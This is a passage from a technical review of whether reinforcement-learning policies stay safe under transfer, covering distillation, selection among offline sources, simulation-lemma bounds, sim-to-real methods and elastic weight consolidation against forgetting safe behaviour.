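The remedy that Ahn and colleagues propose keeps two networks. An online learner gets fresh random parameters at the start of each task and learns that task from scratch, so nothing from earlier tasks can interfere. Once it has finished, a permanent network learns to imitate it by distillation. To keep the permanent network from forgetting, the method also stores a small sample of situations from every earlier task, along with the action probabilities of the policy that had mastered it. The permanent network minimises

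$$\sum_{s \in D} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) + \sum_{(s,k) \in M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

$\pi$ is the permanent network's policy, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the policy the online learner has just finished, and $\pi_k$ is the policy for earlier task $k$. $D$ contains situations from the new task, and $M$ contains the stored samples. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of action probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal.

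With this method, the average loss relative to learning from scratch was at most 0.04 in every sequence, and forgetting was at most 0.05. The reset had to be complete. When the new network started afresh but still received features from the network that stored the earlier tasks, the arm again failed at push-wall.

Resetting the network means that every task needs a full training run. Eight tasks take 24 million steps of training, plus a recording of up to a million steps for each distillation. Fine-tuning also used 3 million steps per task in these experiments, so the reset appears to add almost no training in the comparison. In practice, engineers reuse policies to avoid those steps. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot benefit from useful knowledge in earlier tasks. It preserves old policies but gives new tasks no head start, so it suits a team that has enough data and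 compute but needs one network to handle every task.

The experiments all used the same step budget, so they don't show whether negative transfer gets worse as training gets shorter. They also measured only success rates, which don't show whether an arm that fails at push-wall is harmless or pushing hard against the wall, or whether it is still pursuing its old goal.

### Choosing sources when no trial is possible

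In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out before deployment. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) studies this case. The agent reuses recorded data from earlier tasks instead of finished policies, but it must still decide which sources to trust.

The simulation had one target task and five source tasks, each with four actions. Two sources were close to the target, one was somewhat different, and two were harmful by design. The harmful sources made the fourth action look much better than it was in the target task, where it was the worst on average. With 30 recorded steps per task, that action would appear only about once in the target data and about three times in the two harmful sources combined. An agent that pooled the data from all the tasks could easily conclude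 that the fourth action was good.

Guo's method holds out part of the target data and tests whether each source helps predict it. It drops sources that don't help enough or whose situations differ too much from those in the target data. Finally, it compares the chosen combination with a model trained on target data alone, and uses that model unless the combination predicts better.

Guo compared the resulting policies with those learned from target data alone, in 30 runs at each of five data sizes. A run counted as material harm if the average value of the resulting policy's actions was more than 0.010 below that of the target-only policy. For scale, the target-only policies had average values between −0.30 and −0.23.

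| Steps per task | Harm when using all sources | Harm with selection | Selection kept a harmful source | Selection fell back to target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| 50 | 20 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 80 | 21 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| 120 | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 170 | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

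Selection clearly helped, but keeping out the two harmful sources was not enough to prevent harm. At 80 steps, the method kept a harmful source in only two runs but did material harm in eight, so at least six of those eight runs used only the milder sources.

At 50, 80 and 120 steps, selective transfer estimated action values more accurately on average than target data alone, but its policies were worse on average. A likely reason is that the method selects sources by how well they predict, while harm depends on which action the agent takes. A model can be more accurate across all four actions and still rank the wrong one first. Guo notes that, for this reason, the fallback does not guarantee a good policy.

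Selective transfer did less harm with 30 steps than with 50 or 80, so less data did not always mean more harm. This may be partly because the method fell back to target data in a third of the runs with 30 steps. The policy learned from target data alone was also weakest with 30 steps, so it was easier to match. Guo varied the amounts of target and source data together, so the results do not isolate the situation that usually leads engineers to reuse old policies, where target data is scarce and source data is plentiful.

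To deal more directly with the rare fourth action, the agent also subtracted 0.75 times its uncertainty from each estimated value when choosing an action. With 30 steps per task, this cut the share of situations in which it chose the fourth action from 49 to 23 per cent. The penalty steers the agent away from actions it has seldom seen, which helps if those are the dangerous ones, but a dangerous action that is common in the data would get no such penalty.

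Guo also tested the method on records of people choosing between cards with changing rewards. For each of 156 people, the agent could draw on data from seven others. Even sources picked at random improved the average payoff, and selected sources improved it somewhat more. Nobody had planted misleading sources in that data, so how much selection matters seems to depend on how bad the available sources are.

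In Guo's paper, "safe transfer" means doing no worse than an agent that learns from target data alone. The paper compares policies by value, and its simulation has no hazards or separate cost signal. A policy that matched the target-only policy's value would therefore count as safe even if it broke a safety limit twice as often, while one that gave up some reward to avoid a hazard could count as harmful.

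## Does a policy that was safe in one setting stay safe in another?

Guo's agent had at least a few recorded steps from the target task. In zero-shot reuse, an agent runs its old policy without any such data. Whether the policy stays safe depends on what has changed between the source and target tasks. If only the dynamics have changed, and only slightly, there is a mathematical limit on how much the cost can rise.

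### How much can a small change in dynamics cost?

Suppose that the source and target tasks have the same states, actions and costs. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that an agent following the old policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ in the source task, and let $P'(s' \mid s)$ be the same probability in the target task. The total-variation distance between the two is half the sum of their absolute differences. Suppose that it is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state:

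$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|P'(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s)\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, at most one-thousandth of the probability shifts to different next states.

Let $C(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards in the source task, and $C'(s)$ the same quantity in the target task. Each is the immediate cost plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state onwards. The immediate costs are equal, so they cancel:

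$$C'(s) - C(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P'(s' \mid s)\,\big[C'(s') - C(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P'(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s)\big]\, C(s').$$

Call the largest gap between $C'$ and $C$ in any state $\Delta$. The sum containing $C'(s') - C(s')$ is an average of such gaps, so it is at most $\Delta$. The other sum is the effect of one changed step. If no step costs more than $c_{\max}$, all future cost lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so shifting a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability can add at most $\varepsilon c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

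$$\Delta \le \gamma \Delta + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $c_{\max} = 1$, the discounted cost can rise by up to 9.9, out of a maximum of 100. A policy with zero cost in the source task could therefore incur almost a tenth of the maximum after a change that affects one step in a thousand.

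This result is a form of the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, improve. The usual proof counts some of the shifted probability more than once, so for larger changes the bound exceeds what is possible. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it allows an increase of 198 units. Applied to costs, their exact bound is

$$\Delta \le c_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right],$$

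which comes to 9.0 units for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 66 for $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

Lobel and Parr construct a two-state example to prove that no smaller bound would hold. In a version with costs, the agent stays forever in a harmless state in the source task. In the target task, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of moving to a state that costs 1 unit per step and that it can never leave. Its expected cost in the target task is 9.0 units.

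This example depends on a risk at every step and harm that never ends, so most real changes are milder. If the slip incurs a single cost of 1 and ends the episode, like a fall on the frozen lake, the expected cost is only 0.09.

The bound is of little use for large changes. Making the lake slippery shifts two-thirds of the probability of a typical move, so even the exact bound allows an increase of more than 98 units, although an agent can fall only once per episode. An engineer also needs to know $\varepsilon$, which is hard to estimate without data from the target task.

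### Familiar dangers in unfamiliar places

*Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Kenton, Filos et al., 2019) reports an early experiment on this problem. DQN agents were trained on 5x5 grids that each contained a goal and a cell of lava, and only the layout differed between grids. Each agent trained on between 1 and 1,000 grids and then had one attempt at each of a set of new grids, with no further learning. Running out of time was an acceptable failure, while entering the lava was a catastrophe.

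The agents performed near-optimally on 1,000 training grids but still entered the lava on some new ones. Kenton and colleagues plot how often this happened, on an axis marked up to 9 per cent for the version in which agents uncovered the map as they moved. They also cite earlier work in which agents generalised perfectly to similar grids after training on 10,000, but that work did not measure safety.

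Two changes made catastrophes rarer, even with few training grids, but did not eliminate them. The first averaged the action values of nine separately trained networks, so that one network's mistaken estimate mattered less. The second added a classifier that blocked any action it rated as probably catastrophic. With more than 100 training grids, agents with the classifier solved fewer new grids than plain DQN agents, possibly because the classifier blocked too many safe moves.

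OATML, an Oxford research group, trained five agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent can land in lava about five steps after it jumps. Averaging the agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. The group suspects that averaging made successive actions inconsistent, which is dangerous when an agent cannot change course in mid-air. Disagreement among the five agents did help predict catastrophes, so it could help detect danger while a policy runs.

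In these experiments, the agents had already encountered the danger in training. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, changed the danger's appearance. They trained simulated robots to travel down a hallway without touching walls in their way, then replaced the walls with poles or moving human figures. One robot, Point, controlled its speed and heading directly, while the four-legged Doggo had to learn to walk. Both used a depth camera to sense their surroundings.

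The cost limit was 0.01 per step, or 10 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The table compares the old policy, run unchanged, with a policy that had learned from scratch among the new obstacles.

| Robot and new obstacles | Return, from scratch | Cost, from scratch | Return, zero-shot | Cost, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
| Point, human figures | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
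| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, human figures | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

In three of the four cases, the old policy stayed within the limit. Among the human figures, Point was safer with its old policy than with one trained from scratch. Among the poles, Point's old policy achieved about 70 per cent of the return of a policy trained from scratch, but its cost was 1,000, a hundred times the limit. Knight and Achiam note that a robot trained with walls can get stuck between poles, which may explain this result. The costs for poles and human figures are not directly comparable, because only a robot's first contact with each human figure added to its cost.

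The from-scratch costs cover only finished policies, so they exclude the many collisions during training. Knight and Achiam wanted to avoid those collisions, but they recommended further training in the new environment because they did not expect zero-shot reuse to be reliable. They did not vary the amount of training data or how similar the environments were.

### A safe policy for one patient

Training a policy with an explicit safety limit does not ensure that it stays safe in a new setting, because the limit applies to the training conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight safe-learning algorithms on simulated diabetes treatment, where agents recommended insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on a single patient to represent scarce medical data, then ran it unchanged on nine others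 whose bodies handled insulin differently.

Two of the targets were to keep blood glucose in a healthy range more than 80 per cent of the time and to keep a clinical risk index below 5. On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets for the training patients, but none met either target for the new patients. For those seven, time in the healthy range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points.

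The remaining algorithm, PCPO, did slightly better on new patients than on the training patients. But it kept glucose in range less than 40 per cent of the time for both groups, so its small transfer gap does not show that it was safe.

Kwon and colleagues always trained on one patient, so the results do not show how many patients would be enough. Because the patients were simulated, we also don't know how large the drop would be in real treatment.

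### Training with disturbed actions

Interfering with a policy's actions during training can prepare it for different dynamics. Slipping on the frozen lake works the same way as this interference. If an agent trains on firm ice and some of its moves are altered, it has an incentive to keep away from the holes, which will help if the ice later becomes slippery.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply this idea to simulated robots. They first train a policy without any reward for the target task. It gets a bonus for covering distance, since otherwise it could satisfy the cost limit by standing still. In one version, the robot carries out a mixture of the policy's action and random noise:

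$$a = (1-\alpha)\, a_\pi + \alpha\, z.$$

Here $a_\pi$ is the action the policy chose, $z$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the disturbance. In another version, a second policy learns to choose disturbances that raise the cost as much as possible. A third version rewards the agent for varying its own actions.

The accompanying theorem assumes that the source and target share the same actions, and that each target state can be translated into a source state without losing information that affects future cost. It also assumes that the possible target dynamics differ from one another by no more than some finite amount, and that the cost limit in the target is at least as loose as in the source. Under these assumptions, there is some distance $\delta$ such that any policy that is safe under all dynamics within $\delta$ of the source dynamics is also safe under all the possible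 target dynamics.

An engineer cannot use the theorem to determine how much noise to use. If the target dynamics are very different, $\delta$ may be so large that no policy meets the condition. Zubia and colleagues also explain that a formula linking $\alpha$ to $\delta$ exists only in special cases, so they tested a range of values.

The test robot had to move around without touching hazards. Zubia and colleagues ran each finished policy under 64 combinations of mass and friction, with both ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values. The table gives the expected cost under the worst combination for policies trained with random noise.

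| Noise $\alpha$ | 1 hazard (limit 5) | 5 hazards (limit 8) | 8 hazards and 8 movable vases (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 271.6 | 833.6 |

Noise sometimes cut the worst-case cost by more than 99 per cent, but only two of the policies in the table stayed within their limits, both in the single-hazard layout. None of the policies trained against an adversary or rewarded for varied actions met its limit in the worst case. More noise was not always better, though Zubia and colleagues caution that they trained too few policies to compare noise levels reliably.

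These policies also guided the training of new agents, but robustness alone did not make a policy a good guide. One policy that was safe under all 64 combinations was a poor guide under the worst of them.

### Preparing for an inaccurate simulator

Robot engineers more often use domain randomisation, which trains a policy in many simulations with different physical properties, such as friction. The policy has to meet the safety limit on average across those simulations. But it may be less safe on the real robot than it was on average in simulation, or the robot may behave in ways that none of the simulations include.

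*SPiDR* adds a penalty for actions whose results are uncertain. At each step, several simulators with different physical properties predict the next state. The training cost becomes

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a),$$

where $v(s,a)$ is the variance of the predictions and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy therefore learns to avoid actions on which the simulators disagree.

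If the penalty is at least as large as the possible harm from the simulators' errors, a policy that meets the limit in training will also meet it on the real robot. An engineer cannot check this condition without real data, because simulators that share a flaw can make the same wrong prediction.

In tests on a small race car and a four-legged robot, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it on the real machines, while policies trained with the penalty stayed within it. This is encouraging, but each policy had only five trials on the car and ten on the robot.

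### Moving from a simplified model to the full system

Simulating every part of a machine can take too much computing time, so engineers sometimes train a policy on a simplified model. A model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, might assume that the drone tilts instantly to any commanded angle. In the full system, a separate controller has to tilt the drone towards that angle, which takes time.

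In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how much this delay can reduce safety. Their result applies to systems in which an inner part, such as the drone's tilt, affects an outer part, such as its position, but not the reverse. It also requires the two models to agree exactly whenever the real tilt equals the commanded tilt.

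Suppose that the policy leaves the safe region of the simplified model with probability at most $\delta$ over $T$ steps. On the full system,

$$\Pr(\text{safe through step } T) \;\ge\; 1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\kappa}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

The starting difference between real and commanded tilt is $e_0$. At each step, the controller shrinks the expected difference to a fraction $\kappa$ of its size, while each change of command adds at most $\beta$ times the size of that change. The total expected change of command over the flight is at most $D$. $L$ measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the probabilities of the drone's next position and velocity.

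The proof bounds the difference between the two models' probabilities of a safe flight by adding up the differences in their transition probabilities at each step. Each of these differences is at most $L$ times the expected tilt error at that step. Since each error shrinks by the factor $\kappa$ at every step, its effects add up to at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times its original size.

As an example with invented values, suppose $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.1$, $\kappa = 0.8$, $e_0 = 0$ and $\beta D = 0.1$. The full system is safe with probability at least 0.925, compared with 0.975 for the simplified model. If the commands changed twenty times as much, the formula would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing. An engineer can compensate for an expected drop in the guaranteed probability by training with a smaller $\delta$.

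Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor whose goal lay on the edge of the safe region, so any overshoot was a violation. They varied the controller's response speed and its damping, which suppresses oscillation, and flew each version from 100 starting conditions. Only controllers that were both slow and weakly damped left the safe region. The others could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent, because each was tested on only 100 flights.

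The test supports the general prediction that better tracking makes transfer safer, but it does not confirm the numerical guarantee. The theorem requires the expected number of unsafe steps in a whole flight to be at most $\delta$, while the training code limited a discounted average per step, which is looser. The simulated drone also had no random noise, so even a tiny tilt error always leads to a different next state, and no finite $L$ exists.

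*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) shows that performance can transfer better than safety. When the researchers moved a quadrotor policy unchanged to a more realistic simulator, its velocity-tracking cost differed by only 13 per cent. But the average deepest intrusion into the space around an obstacle rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres over 100 flights, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. The policy had no intrusions on a real quadrotor, though it was tested in only 10 cases. The researchers suggest training with enlarged obstacles to allow for such errors.

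### Hazards that the source task never had

None of these methods guarantees safety against a hazard that was absent from the source task, because the guarantees assume that the same situations are dangerous before and after transfer. In *SPiDR*, the simulated and real tasks share one cost function, and Rabiei and colleagues use the same safe region for both models. The proof by Zubia and colleagues also relies on equal costs in both tasks, although they do not list this assumption.

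The simulation lemma can include a change in costs, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful when a new hazard appears. If the cost of a step can change by up to $\varepsilon_c$, the bound grows by $\varepsilon_c/(1-\gamma)$. A new hazard can change a step's cost from 0 to 1, which adds 100 to the bound when $\gamma = 0.99$, and 100 is already the highest possible total discounted cost.

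On the frozen lake, practising with disturbed moves would teach an agent to keep away from the hole at cell 5, but not from cell 9, where a hole opens only after training.

*EnvTrap* (2026) tests robot policies that were trained only on safe demonstrations and then frozen. In the new scenes, an object lay in the gap of a drawer or in the path of a door, so a movement that had been harmless in training became dangerous. A separate guard helped the robots avoid hazards absent from its own training data, but it also made them less successful in safe scenes. The door hazard was not entirely new, because it involved the same mechanism as hazards the guard had trained on.

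*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) calls it an open question how robots can avoid danger in situations where collecting data would be unethical or impractical. One proposal is to train robots on artificially generated dangerous situations. This spares people and machines from real accidents, but it prepares a robot only for the kinds of hazard the generator produces.

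## Does an agent stay safe while it adapts to a new task?

When an old policy fails on a new task, engineers usually train it further. This training can fix the agent's behaviour on the new task but undo safe behaviour it learned earlier. The agent may also do harm while it is still learning. A method that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the other.

### How new training undoes old caution

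Algorithms such as PPO change a policy's parameters $\theta$ in roughly the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more return action $a$ brings than the policy gets on average in state $s$, so training makes better-than-average actions more likely. The training objective is an average over the states and actions in the agent's recent episodes, which all come from the new task. A state that the agent no longer visits adds nothing to this objective, so if the agent's behaviour there gets worse, training doesn't correct it.

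Each parameter of a neural network policy affects the actions in many states, so an update that improves the agent's move in one cell of the frozen lake can also change its move in another. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, updates would not change its actions in unvisited states.

On the changed lake, where the hole has moved from cell 5 to cell 9, starting from the old policy probably makes matters worse. The old policy first goes down to cell 4. The next cell down, cell 8, is now a dead end between two holes, so the only way forward from cell 4 is right, through cell 5. Training therefore rewards the move that would drop the agent into a hole on the old lake. The route that is safe on both lakes starts by going right from cell 0, which the old policy never does.

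In the experiment by Anisimov and colleagues, the network's input included a label for the agent's current lake, so the network could have learned a separate behaviour for each lake. Plain fine-tuning still made the policy unsafe on the old lake, although the policy chose a safe move in 88 per cent of the cells next to a hole. The standard 4x4 lake has eight such cells, so this corresponds to an unsafe move in only one cell, which is enough to make the policy unsafe if the cell is on the agent's route.

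In a second grid world, the agent had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After fine-tuning, it chose unsafe actions in an average of 7 per cent of the dangerous states. Every test episode on the old task was still safe, because the agent's usual route did not pass through those states. Testing the policy only from its usual starting point would not have revealed the unsafe choices.

### Losing a skill before reaching the place that needs it

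An agent can also forget behaviour that it needs on the new task itself. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated robot arm on four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The arm started with a policy that could do the last two jobs but not the first two. While it practised the early jobs, it lost the ability to do the later ones, and it ended up doing no better than an arm trained from scratch.

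The arm lost the skill quickly and relearned it slowly, so a team with a small training budget might stop before the skill has returned, though the study did not compare budgets. When the arm was also trained to keep imitating its old policy on stored examples from the two jobs it already knew, it completed all four jobs 80 per cent of the time.

Wołczyk and colleagues measured skill, not safety, but safe behaviour may be especially easy to lose in this way. A careful agent rarely gets close to danger, so it collects few examples of how to escape it.

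### Elastic weight consolidation

A common way to reduce forgetting is to penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most on the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

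$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the new task, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is the value of parameter $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ here sets how much the old task matters. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each parameter back to its old value. The stiffness of the spring depends on the Fisher information $F_i$, which for a policy is approximately

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

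where the $N$ states and actions come from running the old policy on the old task. A parameter has a high $F_i$ if small changes to it strongly affect the probabilities of the actions the agent took.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, with what the agent learned from the old task used as a prior probability for each setting of the parameters. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate this prior by a bell curve centred on the old parameters, and the negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance. They tested the method on sets of ten Atari games, each with a maximum score of 1. The agent learned to play several games with EWC, while its total score stayed below 1 without it.

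When a network is penalized for changing its weights as it learns a new task, the penalty should be larger for some weights than for others. In a test with images of handwritten digits, an equal penalty on every weight preserved much of the old skill but kept the network from learning the new task properly.

Even so, a large enough reward can overcome the penalty. Suppose that only one parameter matters and that moving it a distance $x$ from its old value improves the new task's loss by $gx$. The total loss is then $-gx + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda F x^2$, which is lowest at

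$$x = \frac{g}{\lambda F}.$$

Suppose also that the agent's action on the old task becomes unsafe once $x$ exceeds 0.5. With $\lambda F = 10$, a reward slope of $g = 4$ moves the parameter by 0.4, which is safe, but a slope of 6 moves it by 0.6, which is unsafe. The penalty does not rise sharply at $x = 0.5$ because the formula does not include the safety limit. A higher $\lambda$ would keep the parameter closer to its old value but make the new task harder to learn.

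The Fisher values can also miss parameters that matter for safety. They come from situations the agent encountered under the old policy, so a parameter that matters only near a hazard the agent always avoided may get almost no protection.

On the frozen lake, EWC helped but was unreliable. Anisimov and colleagues found that it kept the policy safe on the old lake in six runs out of ten, compared with one in ten for plain fine-tuning. When they tried another layout in three sizes, 30 per cent of old-lake episodes were safe with EWC at 4x4, 10 per cent at 6x6 and 12 per cent at 8x8. With plain fine-tuning, none were safe at any size. Both methods mastered the new lake every time, so success there did not show that the policy was still safe on the old one. Their method, SafeAdapt, replaces EWC's penalty on parameter changes with hard bounds on the parameters.

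### Three robots whose tasks keep changing

Coursey and colleagues tested whether methods for safe learning and methods against forgetting work together. They used three simulated robots:

- A half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, earns reward for speed but has a speed limit. It loses its back or front leg and later gets it back, in a sequence of eight stages of a million steps each.
- A four-legged ant follows the same sequence with its own speed limit, losing two legs at a time.
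- A robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps for each. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost at each step is its tilt in degrees.

The study compared eight methods and ran each five times. The baseline was PPO, which ignores cost. Three methods were designed for safety. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit, while PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID adjust a penalty on cost during training. Two methods addressed forgetting. One was PPO with EWC, and the other was experience replay, which mixes stored experience into each update.

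The remaining two methods were new combinations. Safe EWC adds the EWC penalty to PPO and trains on the reward $r - 5c$, where $c$ is the cost. Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward unchanged but weights each example in the Fisher calculation by $1/(1+c)$, so that the penalty protects high-cost behaviour less.

The table shows the half-cheetah results. Total cost is the cost recorded during training, averaged over visits to each task and then over tasks. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit, as a share of the reward gained through learning.

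| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
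| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

CPO cut the safety cost by 93 per cent compared with PPO, but it forgot more than half of what it had learned about a task before returning to it. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot less than any method except experience replay, which had learned little. A low cost can mean that the robot runs badly, because a slow robot also stays under the speed limit.

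EWC may have contributed little to Safe EWC's results. On its own, it left forgetting on the half-cheetah at 0.242, the same as plain PPO, and reduced cost only slightly. The large improvement came after Coursey and colleagues also subtracted cost from the reward, and they did not test that change without EWC.

They tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. Their proposed explanation is that the cost term was too weak, but it may have had no effect at all. A recorded cost does not depend on the current parameters, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient.

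On the ant, Safe EWC again had the lowest cost, at 312 compared with 9,181 for PPO. EWC alone reduced forgetting from 0.022 to 0.008, but its cost was 11,062, so remembering how to run did not make the ant safer. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, warns more generally that an agent can keep its task performance without keeping its safety.

### A safe arm that does very little

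On the robot arm, Safe EWC had a low cost but a success rate of only 14 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for PPO. Safe EWC looks even worse when the results are broken down by task.

| Task | PPO: success, cost | CPO: success, cost | Safe EWC: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close faucet | 90%, 289,831 | 65%, 106,108 | 3%, 16,750 |
| Push button | 100%, 4,296 | 100%, 8,388 | 39%, 42,172 |
| Close drawer | 77%, 42,504 | 90%, 91,957 | 0%, 16,121 |
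| Average | 89%, 112,210 | 85%, 68,818 | 14%, 25,014 |

Safe EWC almost never closed the faucet or the drawer. It sometimes pushed the button, but its cost on that task was about ten times PPO's. Its low average cost therefore comes from the two tasks it almost never completed.

The size of the penalty may explain this. Safe EWC sets the penalty at 5 times the cost on every robot. The half-cheetah incurs a cost of 1 for each step above the speed limit, so the penalty is 5. The arm incurs a cost of 90 for each step that a mug lies on its side, so the penalty is 450, which could easily lead the arm to avoid the area altogether.

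Individual runs also differed widely. PPO's cost for closing the faucet had a standard deviation of 362,416, larger than its average. On the half-cheetah, Safe EWC's cost was about half of CPO's when the robot was intact, but with the front leg missing it was 359 ± 613, compared with 39 ± 39 for CPO. Five runs are enough to distinguish PPO from the safer methods on the half-cheetah, but not to rank Safe EWC and CPO reliably.

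The same approach has shown some promise on real robots. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combined safe learning with a penalty on changing important parameters, so that a policy trained in varied simulations could keep adapting on a physical robot. According to *Who Improves the Robot?*, the robots forgot less and kept their average safety costs under control in the conditions tested. However, average costs can stay low even when serious violations occasionally occur.

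### When nobody announces the change

Coursey and colleagues told their agents when the task changed. EWC needs this information because it stores the old parameters and calculates the Fisher values at each change. If it misses a change, its penalty may later pull the parameters towards a policy that has already begun to forget the earlier task.

Agents can sometimes detect changes without being told. In the Atari experiments by Kirkpatrick and colleagues, the agent worked out which game it was playing, and giving it the game's identity improved its score only modestly. But Atari games look very different from one another, and a change such as a worn robot joint may not be visible.

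Coursey and colleagues expect subtle changes to be harder to detect but to need less adaptation. That may be true of reward, but a small change can greatly affect safety. For example, tightening the limit on falls changes nothing the agent can see on the lake but can make the old policy unsafe.

### Forgetting is not the same as exploring

Coursey and colleagues report the total cost of constraint violations. Some violations may happen because the agent has forgotten how to respect a constraint, and others because it is trying unfamiliar actions. The total does not separate the two, and neither does their measure of forgetting, which tracks reward or success rather than cost.

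When the robot arm moved from the faucet to the button, CPO's cost rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Coursey and colleagues see this as forgetting. But on the first visit, the arm had never practised pushing the button, so it had no safe way of doing that task to forget. It may have been using a faucet policy where it did not fit. Forgetting is a more convincing explanation for the second visit, when the cost rose again.

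Engineers can test directly for forgetting by switching off learning, returning the agent to the old task and counting its violations, as Anisimov and colleagues did on the lake. To measure the harm from exploration, engineers need to record violations on the new task from the first episode.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe learning on simulated robots, measured violations throughout training. Let $C(t)$ be the average cost per episode after $t$ steps, $d$ the limit and $T$ the length of training. Their measure of cumulative violation is

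$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half the limit, averaged over all of training. Periods below the limit do not cancel out periods above it.

They compared four safe-learning methods this way, training each from scratch. When a simulated humanoid had to run under a speed limit, three of the four methods exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four met it at the end, so testing only the finished policies would have missed the violations. For one of the three, P3O, the average excess was larger than the limit itself.

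Forgetting safe behaviour and meeting new hazards need different remedies. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) preserves old behaviour, so it gives the agent no information about a hazard it has never met. Guides and shields, which steer or block an agent's actions while it explores, can prevent harm during learning, but they do not stop the underlying policy from forgetting earlier behaviour.

### Adding safety to a policy that never had it

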